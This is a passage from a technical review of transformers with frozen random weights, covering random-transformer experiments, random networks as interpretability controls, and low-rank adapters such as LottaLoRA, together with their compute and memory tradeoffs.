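The random layers partly learned copying and addition but learned almost nothing about Rule 90. Their error on Rule 90 was above 0.4 even at length 10, where the Gemma layers made almost no mistakes, so input length doesn't explain the failure. At length 20, the Gemma layers also beat the small trained transformer, with an error of 0.0001 against 0.022. The small transformer did better at length 30, which was beyond the training lengths for Rule 90. Good frozen layers can therefore outperform a small trained network, but this depends on the task and the length of the input.

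This comparison has a weakness like the one in the GPT-2 dispute, because Bektursun used a single learning rate, 0.0003, for the frozen models on these tasks but tried two for the small trained transformer. A tuned rate might narrow the gap between random and pretrained layers. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers added ten-digit numbers perfectly, so the poor result on addition doesn't hold for random transformers in general.

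## What can a transformer with random inner weights compute?

Zhong and Andreas trained only the tables at the two ends of their random transformers, which then added ten-digit numbers perfectly. They used no masks and trained no scales or shifts. Training the tables is enough because their vectors help determine what the random layers do.

### Steering random attention

A transformer starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The vector's length is the network's width. The network adds a second vector for the token's position, and each layer then adds its results to the sum. At the end, the output table acts as the readout.

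Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. A separate matrix turns each token's vector into a value, and attention adds up the values in those proportions. The feed-forward network has one hidden layer and processes each token separately, so only attention can move information from one token to another.

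With random query and key matrices, the attention pattern still depends on the token vectors, so it isn't arbitrary. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and the random query and key matrices combine into a matrix M with the rows (0.3, −1.2) and (0.8, 0.5). The match score between tokens x and y is xᵀMy. For x = (1, 0), this is the dot product of (0.3, −1.2) and y. A token with the vector (0.3, −1.2) gets a score of 1.53, and one with the vector (1.2, 0.3) gets 0. If x attends only to these two tokens, softmax gives them 82% and 18% of the attention.

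Training the embedding table can therefore control which tokens attend to which, without changing M. But each token has only one vector, which has to produce useful results in every attention head and feed-forward block it passes through. This is easier in a wider network, where each vector has more dimensions.

### Four tasks and two widths

The main networks had two layers and a width of 1,024, with 25.2 million random inner weights. The trained tables held between 90,000 numbers (for parentheses) and 627,000 (for retrieval), or 0.4% to 2.4% of the total. In the retrieval task, the network reads up to 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and has to give that marker's value. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs.

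| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

A network that picked one of the listed values at random would score about 13% on retrieval, so neither narrow network had learned it. Modular addition is more informative because the fully trained network can do the task with 16 numbers per token, while a random network of that width fails completely. As with random features, a random network has to be much larger than a trained one to perform the same computation.

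The wide random transformers also beat a fully trained LSTM of the same width on ten-digit addition, where the LSTM scored 53%. They beat the wide fully trained transformer on parentheses too, but Zhong and Andreas attribute the trained model's score of 92.3% to poorly chosen training settings.

They then froze some of the tables as well:

| Trained tables | Addition modulo 199 | Retrieval | Ten-digit addition | Balanced parentheses |
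|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Tokens and positions only | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens and output only | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |

Training only the output table is the random-features method from earlier sections, and it does badly. On modular addition, it fitted 47.9% of the training examples but was no better than guessing on new ones. It scored 92.3% on parentheses, but a cruder transformer that replaced attention with a plain sum over the preceding tokens scored 97.3%. The cruder model also scored 26.4% on ten-digit addition, so scores around 27% there probably require very little adding.

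The input tables matter more because they affect every later step, including the attention patterns, while the output table can only combine the last layer's outputs. Ten-digit addition also needs trained position embeddings, presumably because the network must line up the matching digits of two numbers.

The solutions resemble those of fully trained transformers. For modular addition, the token vectors form circles, like the hours on a clock face. On a circle with 199 places, moving 150 places from 0 and then another 100 leads to place 51, which is the remainder when 250 is divided by 199. For retrieval, each value attends to its marker in the first layer, and the final marker attends to the matching value in the second. Researchers had previously found this two-step pattern, called an induction head, in fully trained language models.

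### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute these successes to what they call subspace selection. A random transformer computes something different in every region of its high-dimensional vector space, and in some small subspace it happens to carry out the computation the task needs, up to a relabeling of inputs and outputs. Training the tables moves the vectors into that subspace.

To test this, they measured how much of the variation in the hidden vectors lies along the ten directions that vary most. In a network 1,024 wide, ten directions would hold about 1% of the variation if it were spread evenly. For modular addition, the top ten directions held 73% in the random transformer's input vectors, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. The ten most variable individual units held only about 3%. The activity is concentrated in a few directions, but each direction involves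 many units, so training the tables hasn't selected a small subnetwork as a mask would.

On these tasks, fully trained networks also concentrate their activity in a few directions, sometimes more strongly than networks with random inner weights. After the first layer of the retrieval network, the top ten directions held 84% of the variation with full training and 30% with random inner weights. The tasks require few dimensions. To check parentheses, for example, a network can add 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtract 1 for each closing one. The sequence is balanced if the count ends at zero and never falls below it, so the network needs to store only a few numbers per token, however long the sequence is. Zhong and Andreas construct a solution to modular addition that uses only six dimensions.

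If this account is right, random transformers should struggle with computations that need many dimensions at once. Zhong and Andreas tested this with a task they call circuit imitation. Their targets were small random transformers with three layers and widths from 4 to 128, whose weights they enlarged to make the predictions vary more. For each target, they trained the tables of a different random transformer to reproduce the target's predictions on sequences of 40 random tokens.

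The imitation error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Fully trained transformers did much better, and random transformers up to 512 wide only performed like much narrower or shallower trained ones. This is good evidence for the account, since the targets differed in width but not in the kind of computation. It also shows that training the tables is much weaker than masking, which can turn a large enough random network into a near-copy of any target. A mask can keep or remove each inner weight separately, while training the tables leaves all the inner weights unchanged.

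### Memorizing and telling stories

In the memorization test from the first section, each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers has a random answer between 1 and 512, so each answer takes 9 bits to store. The random transformer, with a width of 128, stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for full training.

One likely reason is that the pairs share their vectors. Each number appears in 512 pairs but has only one vector, so changing that vector to fix one answer disturbs the other 511. A fully trained network also has only one vector per number in its tables, but it can adjust how the inner layers combine two vectors.

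Language needs both rules and memorized facts. On TinyStories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 nats, only about as good as a fully trained network of width 32. The random transformer's stories stay on topic and are mostly grammatical, but they don't make much sense. In one, "Max fell down and hurt his knee. Max cried and came to him."

The random model also concentrated its activity in fewer directions than the fully trained one. After the fourth layer, its top ten directions held 32% of the variation, compared with 18% in the trained model. The additional dimensions presumably help with writing stories.

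Random transformers with two layers had a lower loss than those with four. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found the same problem on ten-digit addition, where accuracy fell from 100% with two random layers to 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. They attribute the drop to rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. Once the vectors are too similar, no output table can distinguish them. On Wikipedia text, the average covariance between the final vectors of different tokens was about 0.002 with two layers and 0.054 with 32.

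Dong and colleagues suggest that this collapse also explains subspace selection. That seems doubtful for the shallow networks that worked, because in the modular addition experiment the concentration was strongest in the input vectors, before any random layer had acted on them. Collapse better explains why deep random transformers fail.

### Which random parts do the damage?

A random transformer has random attention and random feed-forward blocks, so its poor results on language could come from either. Dong and colleagues froze one part at a time and trained everything else, including the tables. Their networks follow the design of Llama, Meta's family of language models.

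Two variants of the transformer freeze attention in different ways. One keeps only the query and key matrices random, so the attention pattern still depends on the tokens. The other, called MixiT, fixes the pattern itself, so the seventh token always receives the same share of the third, whatever the two tokens are.

| Random part | WikiText loss (nats) | Web text loss (nats) | Retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Bits memorized per trained parameter |
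|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% | 99.99% | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward blocks | not reported | not reported | 100% | 99.9% | 1.13 |
| Queries and keys | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 2.25 |
| Attention pattern | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11.2% | 48.6% | 2.18 |

In repeated retrieval, the network finds what followed the last occurrence of a token, looks up that result in the same way, and continues for up to 16 steps.

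With random queries and keys, perplexity on WikiText rose only from about 16 to 22, while fixing the attention pattern raised it to about 42. MixiT, whose pattern is fixed, scored 11.2% on retrieval, again about what picking a listed value at random would achieve. It can't find a particular marker because its attention pattern doesn't depend on where the marker is. With random queries and keys, the trained parts can still shape the vectors so that the right tokens match, and Dong and colleagues found induction heads in this variant too.

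They also prove that one attention layer with random queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward block, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of sequences, provided that each of the function's outputs depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The proof of this universal approximation theorem treats each attention head as a random feature and doesn't give a practical estimate of how many heads are needed.

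But most of the weights in a transformer with random queries and keys are still trained. In the memorization test, this variant trained 724,352 of its 790,400 parameters, or 92%. In the language models, the query and key matrices make up only about an eighth of the weights in each layer. The experiment is good evidence that these weights need little training, but it doesn't show how well a language model could do with most of its weights random.

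Memorization was lowest, at 1.13 bits per parameter, when the feed-forward blocks were frozen. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives this figure for the variant with random queries and keys, but it follows from the 19% accuracy and 394,880 trained parameters reported for frozen feed-forward blocks. The true gap to full training may be larger than the table shows, because the fully trained network memorized every pair and might have stored more than 2.98 bits per parameter if there had been more to learn.

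The fixed pattern did well where the useful positions don't depend on the content. When two ten-digit numbers are added, the matching digits are always the same distance apart, and MixiT scored 100%, even with 16 layers. It also classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for full training, probably because the individual words mostly reveal the sentiment. On parentheses, accuracy rose from 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256, since each head adds another random pattern for the trained layers to use.

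Machine translation gives a similar picture, in an earlier and larger comparison. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, trained a transformer with 213 million parameters to translate Turkish into English. Freezing any one of its three components at random values lowered the BLEU score by only one or two points, but freezing two could be disastrous:

| Trained components | Share of parameters trained | BLEU |
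|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24.3 |
| Embeddings and attention | 52% | 23.2 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 82% | 22.6 |
| Embeddings and feed-forward | 64% | 22.3 |
| Attention only | 35% | 21.5 |
| Feed-forward only | 47% | 20.8 |
| Embeddings only | 17% | 4.4 |

Trained attention and feed-forward blocks can largely replace each other, but trained embeddings can't replace both. For translation, the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas therefore corresponds to the worst choice of what to train. Bogoychev found the opposite for language modeling, where the embeddings were the most important component to train, so the ranking depends on the task.

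The models got worse when Bogoychev replaced the random components with frozen matrices that pass each number through unchanged. The trained parts apparently benefit from having many random combinations of those numbers to work with.

The effect on training time is less clear. With random queries and keys, Dong and colleagues' model processed 24% more examples per second than the fully trained one, but had a slightly higher loss after the same number of steps. They don't report how long the fully trained model took to reach that loss. Bogoychev's partly frozen models also ran slightly faster per step, but needed so many more passes through the data that all of them took longer to train overall.

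In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) tried the reverse of a random transformer by fixing the input embeddings and training the inner layers. Bochkov made the embeddings from pictures of the characters in each token, so they aren't random, but they contain no information about meaning. With 0.5 billion parameters, the model's loss during training was nearly identical to that of a model with trained embeddings. Trained inner layers can evidently make up for uninformative embeddings much better than trained embeddings do for random inner layers.

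Bochkov also reports that the fixed embeddings raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 11.4% to 22.3%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so neither score is evidence of knowledge or reasoning.

### Random transformers as a control

Interpretability researchers often look for recognizable patterns inside a network to work out how it computes its answers. But two of these patterns, induction heads and circular embeddings, can appear even when the attention weights are random. Training the other parts of the network produces these patterns, so finding one doesn't show that the attention weights learned anything. Zhong and Andreas also conclude that inspecting weight matrices, without looking at how the model behaves on real inputs, may reveal little about what it has learned. The query and key matrices in their retrieval network are random numbers,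 so someone studying them alone would find no sign of retrieval.

Other researchers use completely untrained transformers as a control. If a method finds as much in a random network as in a trained one, its findings don't depend on training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to reproduce a model's hidden vectors using only a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit represents one feature. A language model then describes each unit, and the unit gets a high score if its description helps to predict which tokens activate it.

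Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized all the weights in some versions, and everything except the token tables in another. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random and trained versions scored similarly. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

That last result suggests that the scores reflected token identity, which random layers preserve. A unit can therefore respond reliably to one particular word without any learning. If a vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an autoencoder can still separate. Heap and colleagues found that units at every depth of the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, units in later layers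 responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract features. The average score doesn't show this difference because "responds to the word Tuesday" can accurately describe a unit in either kind of network.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) did separate trained models from random ones, by looking for readable features directly in the dimensions of a model's vectors instead of using an autoencoder. Across three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, the average detection score was between 0.76 and 0.84 with trained weights and between 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the 0.75 threshold in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. An open-ended search of the random models found only one candidate, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely" and "itched". Heap and colleagues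 also mention earlier work in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

Random weights can also go in the autoencoder instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with partly frozen ones on the same trained language model. The frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse when a classifier could use five units to detect a concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similarly small gaps for such controls, such as 0.87 against 0.90 for description quality. But it also cites a test on a known circuit, where trained autoencoders were much better at controlling the model's behavior. Tests that change what a model does are harder to pass with random weights than tests of whether a unit is easy to describe.

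Probes, which are simple readouts trained to predict some property from a model's hidden vectors, have the same problem. A probe on an untrained transformer is just a readout on random features, so it ought to do better than guessing on many tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random copies of it. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish.) If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

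p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to analyze text. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the tokens and remains after a pass through random layers.

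The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random copies kept the trained token table, so the comparison isolates what the inner layers add. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through all the random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly and ended far above the random copies. Much of the model's geographic information was therefore already in its token table.

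## Can small low-rank additions make a random network match full training?

Random transformers with trained token tables were poor at language, partly because training the tables leaves the inner weights unchanged. Low-rank adapters do change the inner weights, but only in a few directions per matrix. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced them as a way to fit pretrained models to new tasks while training few weights. Hazan and colleagues added them to random weights and reported results close to full training on a wide range of tasks.

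### How much an adapter can change

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, a rank-r adapter BA has r(m + n) trained numbers, because B has r columns of length m and A has r rows of length n. The attention matrices in the largest network below are 1,664 by 1,664, so a rank-8 adapter for one of them has 26,624 trained numbers, just under 1% of the number of entries in the matrix. At rank 832, half the matrix's width, the adapter would have as many trained numbers as the matrix has entries.

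A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. The correction can therefore respond to only r directions of the input, and along all the others the layer just applies W. A large random square matrix is hard to cancel this way because it stretches no direction by more than about twice the typical amount. Each direction therefore accounts for at most about four times an equal share of the matrix's total squared size. With 1,664 directions, a rank-8 adapter can cancel at most about 8 × 4 / 1,664 of that total, or 2%.

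A small adapter can't turn a random matrix into an arbitrary target matrix. But the network only has to produce the right outputs, and these depend on the combined effect of the adapters in all its layers. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) concludes that a given task needs a lower rank when the frozen network is larger or already close to the target. In its experiments, pretraining the frozen network reduced the rank needed to bring the error near zero.

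### LottaLoRA

Hazan and colleagues call their method LottaLoRA. Each adapted layer turns its input x into

β·W·x + (α/r)·B·A·x

W is random and never changes. Training adjusts A, B and the single number β, which scales the random matrix's contribution. α is a constant chosen in advance. Training usually also adjusts the token tables or the output layer.

At the start, β is 1, A is random and B is all zeros, so the network is exactly the random one. The slope of the loss is then zero for every entry of A, because B multiplies A's output by zero. The first training step changes B, so A can start learning from the second step.

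The random weights must also have a suitable scale. In a deep network for graph data, the initial loss was about 10¹¹ before Hazan and colleagues set the standard deviation of the weights to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit.

### The nine benchmarks

Hazan and colleagues say that LottaLoRA recovers 96% to 100% of fully trained performance on nine benchmarks while training 0.5% to 40% of the parameters. Eight of the nine are in this table.

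| Task | Full training | Adapters on frozen weights | Share of parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.8% | 87.7% | 38% |
| Subject areas of research papers | 71.9% | 70.1% | 36% |
| Deaths in intensive care (AUROC) | 0.836 | 0.832 | 3.7% |
| Molecules active against HIV (AUROC) | 0.776 | 0.756 | 11% |
| Simulated running robot (score) | 91.9 | 94.3 | 37% |
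| Flower species, partly pretrained | 96.8% | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| Film reviews | 85.7% | 85.1% | 0.5% |

AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ninth benchmark, language modeling on WikiText-103, falls well outside the claimed range and is missing from the paper's chart of recovered performance.

Reporting results as a percentage of the fully trained score makes the differences look small. Guessing would reach 58% of that score on film reviews and 64% on the molecule task. On CIFAR-10, a network that reaches 97% of the fully trained score makes a third more errors than the fully trained network.

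The flower network is an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and without pretraining its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 54.3%. Hazan and colleagues attribute the 40-point difference to pretrained attention weights, but this contradicts their statement that the 94.0% version also has random matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers. The drop also doesn't measure how much accuracy random weights lose compared with full training, because the fully trained network was pretrained too. With only 2,040 training images for 102 species, a transformer trained in full from a random start would probably have done badly as well.

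The film-review network is harder to classify because Hazan and colleagues describe it in one place as a pretrained DistilBERT (a small version of BERT) and in another as a new three-layer transformer. In the second description, the only part of DistilBERT that the network clearly reuses is the method of splitting text into tokens.

That leaves six benchmarks where the frozen weights were clearly random. On these, LottaLoRA came within a few percent of full training, and it beat full training on the robot task. This is decent evidence that the same procedure works across very different kinds of network.

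The small shares of trained parameters are less impressive than they seem, because some of the networks were much larger than necessary. On the intensive-care task, a fully trained network with 2,210 parameters scored 0.831, about the same as the random network with 3,482 trained parameters. Shrinking the random network to the size of the fully trained one raised the rank it needed from 1 to 4. Hazan and colleagues propose measuring a task's complexity by the smallest sufficient rank, much like intrinsic dimension, but that rank evidently depends on the network too.

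### Does the random matrix do anything?

If W is all zeros, the adapters still form a network in which every adapted matrix has rank r. Comparing this network with LottaLoRA shows what the random weights contribute. Hazan and colleagues ran this control on MNIST and also tried drawing new random matrices during training.

| Matrix under the adapters | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed (three network sizes) | 90.6–92.7% | 93.6–95.4% | 95.4–96.8% |
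| All zeros | 91.0% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 68.0% | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| Two random matrices per training step | 42.5% | 54.9% | 91.2% |
| Four random matrices per training step | 41.5% | 47.7% | 56.3% |

The adapters account for nearly all of the performance on this task. At rank 2 and above, replacing the random matrix with zeros makes almost no difference. At rank 1, zeros are somewhat worse, scoring 82.9% against 85.1% to 89.3% with random weights.

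Hazan and colleagues drew the random weights from 22 distributions, including one with only two possible values, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 points. They conclude that the random values are interchangeable. That is true, but the random matrix is also unnecessary on MNIST, so the choice of distribution could hardly have mattered.

They regard the harm from redrawing the random matrix as the best evidence that it is "structurally necessary". But it can't be necessary on MNIST, where a matrix of zeros does just as well. At rank 2, a matrix redrawn every epoch is 23 points worse than no matrix, because the adapters are adjusted to one random signal and then receive another. The experiment shows that a random matrix, if there is one, has to stay the same, just as a readout needs its hidden units to stay the same, but it doesn't show that the matrix helps.

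The trained values of β are also weak evidence. In the language models, the median β was about 0.92, and Hazan and colleagues interpret positive values as a sign that training makes use of the random matrix. But β starts at 1 and may stay close to it because changing it has little effect on the loss. Their settings also include weight decay, which shrinks trained numbers slightly at every step. If weight decay was applied to β, it alone would have lowered β to about 0.84.

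The robot task offers better evidence that random weights can help. When the matrices were redrawn every epoch, training reduced β to below 0.001, so the network relied almost entirely on its adapters. This network scored 4 at rank 1 and 91.0 at rank 8, while one with a fixed random matrix scored 61 and 91.8. The comparison is imperfect because the redrawing also disrupted training before β became small. Still, a fixed random matrix plausibly helps most at very low rank, since a rank-1 layer without one can pass on only a single number.

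### Language models on WikiText-103

This table covers all five sizes of Hazan and colleagues' language models, including the few compared in the first section, with rank-8 adapters on the random weights. The losses are training losses in nats per token at the end of one pass through the data. The last column includes the token table.

| Nominal size | Full training | Random weights with adapters | Gap | Trained parameters with random weights |
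|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 5.007 | 5.639 | 0.63 | 2.1 million |
| 30M | 3.757 | 4.681 | 0.92 | 12.5 million |
| 300M | 3.252 | 4.191 | 0.94 | 34.2 million |
| 600M | 3.185 | 4.058 | 0.87 | 45.6 million |
| 900M | 3.156 | 3.950 | 0.79 | 56.9 million |

At the largest size, labeled "900M" but actually 1.21 billion parameters, the perplexity is about 52 with random weights and 23 with full training. The random network's token table has 53.2 million trained numbers and its adapters only 3.6 million, so it is mostly a random transformer in the sense of the previous section, with small additions. The table also grows with the network, from 2 million numbers to 53 million, so some of the improvement with size may come from the larger trained table. Without a run that trains only the table, it is hard to tell how much the adapters add. Raising the adapters' rank from 1 to 8 lowered the loss from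 4.160 to 3.950.

The adapters cover only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward blocks, which hold two-thirds of the inner weights, stay completely random. Rank-8 adapters on the four attention matrices in each of 34 layers contain 3.62 million numbers, which accounts for all the adapter parameters. Dong and colleagues found that random feed-forward blocks made a transformer much worse at memorizing, so leaving these blocks without adapters may have made the language models considerably worse.

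Hazan and colleagues' central practical result is that the 900M random network beats the fully trained 3M one "at matched trainable parameter count". That count leaves out the token tables. If they are included, the random network has 24 times as many trained parameters as the 3M one, and even without them it has 11 times as many. The closest match in trained parameters at a useful size is between the 300M random network, with 34.2 million, and the fully trained 30M one, with 30.0 million. In that comparison, the fully trained network does better by 0.43 nats.

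The gap narrows after 300M, and Hazan and colleagues suggest that the two methods may converge at larger sizes, but every network saw only about 141 million tokens. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 1.3 billion parameters on 23.1 billion tokens, about 160 times as many, to suit its size. The largest fully trained network therefore had too little data, and tripling the nominal size from 300M to 900M lowered the loss from full training by only 0.10 nats, compared with 0.24 for the random network. With enough data, full training would probably have gained more from the extra size. Four of the five sizes also had only one run each.

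Better settings might help the random networks. The low-rank correction is multiplied by α/r, which shrinks as the rank r rises. With α = 16, this factor is 2 at rank 8 but 0.5 at rank 32. Replacing it with α/√r cut the validation perplexity of a rank-32 model at the 300M size from 160 to 114. Hazan and colleagues take this to mean that poor adapter scaling accounts for a substantial part of the gap to full training.

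### Earlier tests with more data

Hazan and colleagues did not run a zero-matrix control on language, but *GaLore* (2024), a paper about saving memory during training, includes something very close to one. It compares full training of Llama-style models with training adapters on a fixed random matrix and training low-rank matrices alone. The adapters have ranks of 128 to 512 and cover the feed-forward blocks as well as attention, and each method has its own tuned learning rate. The table gives validation perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text.

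| Size | Full training | Random matrix with adapters | Low-rank matrices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 34.06 | 34.99 | 78.18 |
| 130M | 25.08 | 33.92 | 45.51 |
| 350M | 18.80 | 25.58 | 37.41 |
| 1B | 15.56 | 19.21 | 142.53 |

Unlike on MNIST, the random matrix makes a big difference here. It lowers perplexity at every size, by a factor of more than seven at the largest.

From 130M upward, a random network with adapters has about the same perplexity as a fully trained network of the next smaller size. The random 1B model is slightly worse than the fully trained 350M one, even though it was trained on twice as many tokens. The gap to full training narrows from 0.31 nats at 350M to 0.21 at 1B, which gives some support to the trend on WikiText-103. But the rank also doubled between those two sizes, so the narrowing may be due to the higher rank rather than the random weights.

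Lialin and colleagues trained rank-128 adapters on random networks of 60 million to 350 million parameters. They compared each with a smaller, fully trained network that had about as many trained parameters, counting token tables. The fully trained network did better at all four sizes. The random 350-million-parameter network, with 125 million trained parameters, had a perplexity of 57.1, while a fully trained network of 130 million parameters reached 23.7.

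The 57.1 is far worse than the 25.6 in the table for the same nominal size. The *GaLore* run used twice the rank and a tuned learning rate, so this method's results evidently vary a lot with the setup. But even 25.6 is worse than the result for the fully trained 130M model in the same table.

No independent replication of LottaLoRA seems to exist yet. The closest are these two earlier papers, which used adapters on random weights only as a baseline. They had no trained β, but their adapters had higher ranks and were trained on far more data. The random networks still fell short of full training.

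Lialin and colleagues also found that adapters work much better after a little full training. At 130M parameters, adapters on random weights had a perplexity of 34.2. Training the full network for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps and using adapters for the rest lowered this to 25.5, close to the 23.7 of full training. Lottery tickets in large networks likewise needed some early training, and weights from shortly after the start worked much better for them than random ones.

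ReLoRA repeatedly merges its low-rank adapters into the main weights and starts new ones. Each round makes a low-rank change to the weights, but the rounds add up to a change of much higher rank. At 1.3 billion parameters, ReLoRA after a period of full training reached a perplexity of 17.3, compared with 16.8 for full training alone. Both the initial full training and the merging change the main weights, so they are no longer random or fixed.

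### Low-rank training without a random matrix

The 142.53 in the table looks like a training failure, since the same method did better with smaller networks. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, explain how such failures arise. Suppose a weight is the product of two trained numbers, w = b·a. If the loss has slope s with respect to w, a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by about −ηs(a² + b²). With a = b = 1, the change is about 2ηs in size. With b = 10 and a = 0.1, w is still 1, but the change is about 100ηs. The factors can become this unequal during training, and the same learning rate then produces much larger steps. In a low-rank transformer, Janson and colleagues measured weight-matrix changes 10 to 30 times as large as those in ordinary training.

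Their remedy, Spectron, limits the change in the product. Write ‖B‖ for the most that B stretches any vector. If the changes to A and B each stretch vectors by at most ρ, with ρ no larger than 1, the change in BA is at most

ρ‖A‖ + ρ‖B‖ + ρ² ≤ ρ(‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1)

Setting ρ = η/(‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1) keeps this below η, however lopsided the factors are.

With this method, a 454M low-rank model had the same final loss as an ordinary 780M model trained with equal compute. Its perplexity was 12.1, against 14.6 for a low-rank model of the same size without it. The ranks are a quarter of the matrices' width, so a square matrix needs half as many numbers as usual, which is still far more than a rank-8 adapter would use. Janson and colleagues' low-rank models take longer to train because their code for the thin matrices is less optimized.

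Other designs also do well without a frozen matrix. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested CoLA, which puts a nonlinear function between the two thin matrices. At 350M parameters, CoLA had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 19.4 for full training and 30.0 for ReLoRA without the initial full training. *LaX* (2025) reports that plain low-rank models perform poorly from 60M to 1B parameters, but its modification makes them competitive with specialized methods such as CoLA.

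A fixed random matrix therefore seems to be one way to make low-rank training work, though it requires a lot of computation. A rank-r layer with m outputs and n inputs needs about r(m + n) multiplications per token, and the random matrix adds another mn.

### What fixed random weights save

Freezing a weight removes two of the six operations that it needs per token in full training. For a network with N weights, of which T are trained, the compute as a share of full training is

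(4N + 2T)/(6N) = 2/3 + T/(3N)

This is 68% for the 900M model. Hazan and colleagues measured no speedup from this at 300M and above, and their 30M model ran 27% slower with adapters than with full training.

Memory savings are larger. A trained weight takes about 16 bytes and a fixed one takes 2, because training also stores each trained weight's slope and running averages. In a very large network with few trained weights, the memory used for these could shrink almost eightfold. But training also has to store hidden values from every layer for the backward pass, and freezing weights doesn't reduce those much. The measured saving in total memory was 10% at 30M, 28% at 300M and 36% at 900M.

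GaLore also saves memory, but it trains every weight and keeps its running averages in a compressed, low-rank form. In the 1B comparison, *GaLore* estimates the memory for weights and running averages at 7.8 GB for full training, 6.2 GB for adapters on random weights and 4.4 GB for GaLore. GaLore reached a perplexity of 15.6, almost the same as full training.

Storage looks like the clearest gain. The 900M network takes 2,312 megabytes at two bytes per weight, or 650 at four bits. With random weights, the file only has to store the seed, the adapters and the token table, which total 109 megabytes. Whoever loads the model has to use the same random number generator, because different software can produce different weights from the same seed.

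All these savings are for networks of equal size, but a random network has to be larger to perform as well as a fully trained one. In the *GaLore* table, the random 1B model does about as well as the fully trained 350M one. Although the random model takes a third less compute per weight to train, it still needs nearly twice as much per token as the 350M model. It also needs about three times as much to run, because fixing a weight saves no computation at that stage. The comparison is much worse for the random network on WikiText-103, where a fully trained 30M network beats a 900M random one with about a twenty-seventh of the training compute. The trained network also takes up only 57 megabytes, so the random one has no storage advantage either.

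Hazan and colleagues accept that random weights are no more efficient on ordinary chips, but they hope special hardware will change that. Signed constants would let a chip avoid most multiplications here too. The weights could also be built into the chip's circuits or generated from the seed instead of being fetched from memory. The researchers also suggest analog chips that use accidental manufacturing differences as the random weights. They think a dedicated chip could make the frozen part 10 to 100 times more efficient.

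Nobody has measured this for LottaLoRA, and the evidence that two-valued or similarly coarse weights are good enough comes from MNIST and the film reviews. Hazan and colleagues cite Google's first TPU, a neural-network chip that did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as other processors of its time, but it ran ordinary trained networks, so its efficiency isn't evidence for random weights in particular. A manufacturer could also build trained weights into a chip, but it would be out of date as soon as someone trained a better model. A chip with random weights could stay in use, including for training, because new models would need only new adapters and token tables.

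## Can one random network serve many different tasks?

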